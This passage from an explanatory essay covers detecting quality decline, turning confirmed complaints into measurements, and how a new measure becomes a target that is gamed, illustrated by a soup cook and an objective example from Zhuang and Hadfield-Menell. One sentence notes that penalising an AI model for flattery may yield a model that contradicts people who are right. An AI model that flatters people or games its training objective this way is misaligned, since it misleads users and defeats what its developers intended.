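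A company can get some of the same information from real faults, without deceiving anyone. When it discovers a server problem, it can compare complaints from customers whose requests went through the faulty servers with complaints from the rest. A gradual release allows the same kind of comparison, which is most useful if the company randomly chooses who gets the new version first and customers can't easily tell which version they have. Neither method measures how often people would complain about a change that never happened.

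### Turning a confirmed report into a measurement

A confirmed report of decline may reveal a quality that no one was measuring. If customers were right that the soup had become watery, the owner should add a test of thickness to her regular checks. She should first confirm that the test distinguishes the watery soup from the old recipe, because a test that can't detect a decline she already knows about is unlikely to detect the next one. A software company can turn users' failed sessions into test cases, but it should also add new cases of the same kind so that engineers don't fix only the original examples.

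The new measure can then become a target. If the owner pays the cook a bonus for thick soup, the cook can add flour, and the soup will pass the test but may taste worse than before. Similarly, a developer who penalises an AI model for flattery could produce one that contradicts people when they are right.

Adding a missing quality still helps. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's social feed example, adding a third quality to the objective would raise the total value from 14.1 to 17.3, out of a possible 20. The fourth quality would stay at zero, so people might soon complain about that instead.

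The owner can make gaming harder by keeping some checks separate from bonuses and not telling the cook which ones she will use. She should also continue the blind tastings. If the thickness score rises while tasters increasingly prefer the old soup, the score no longer measures what customers wanted. But a cook who repeatedly changes the soup in response to the owner's verdicts can still work out what she is measuring.

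Every new measure adds to the number of false alarms, as repeated testing does. So the owner should drop measures that duplicate others, and set a stricter threshold for raising an alarm on those where a small decline would do little harm.
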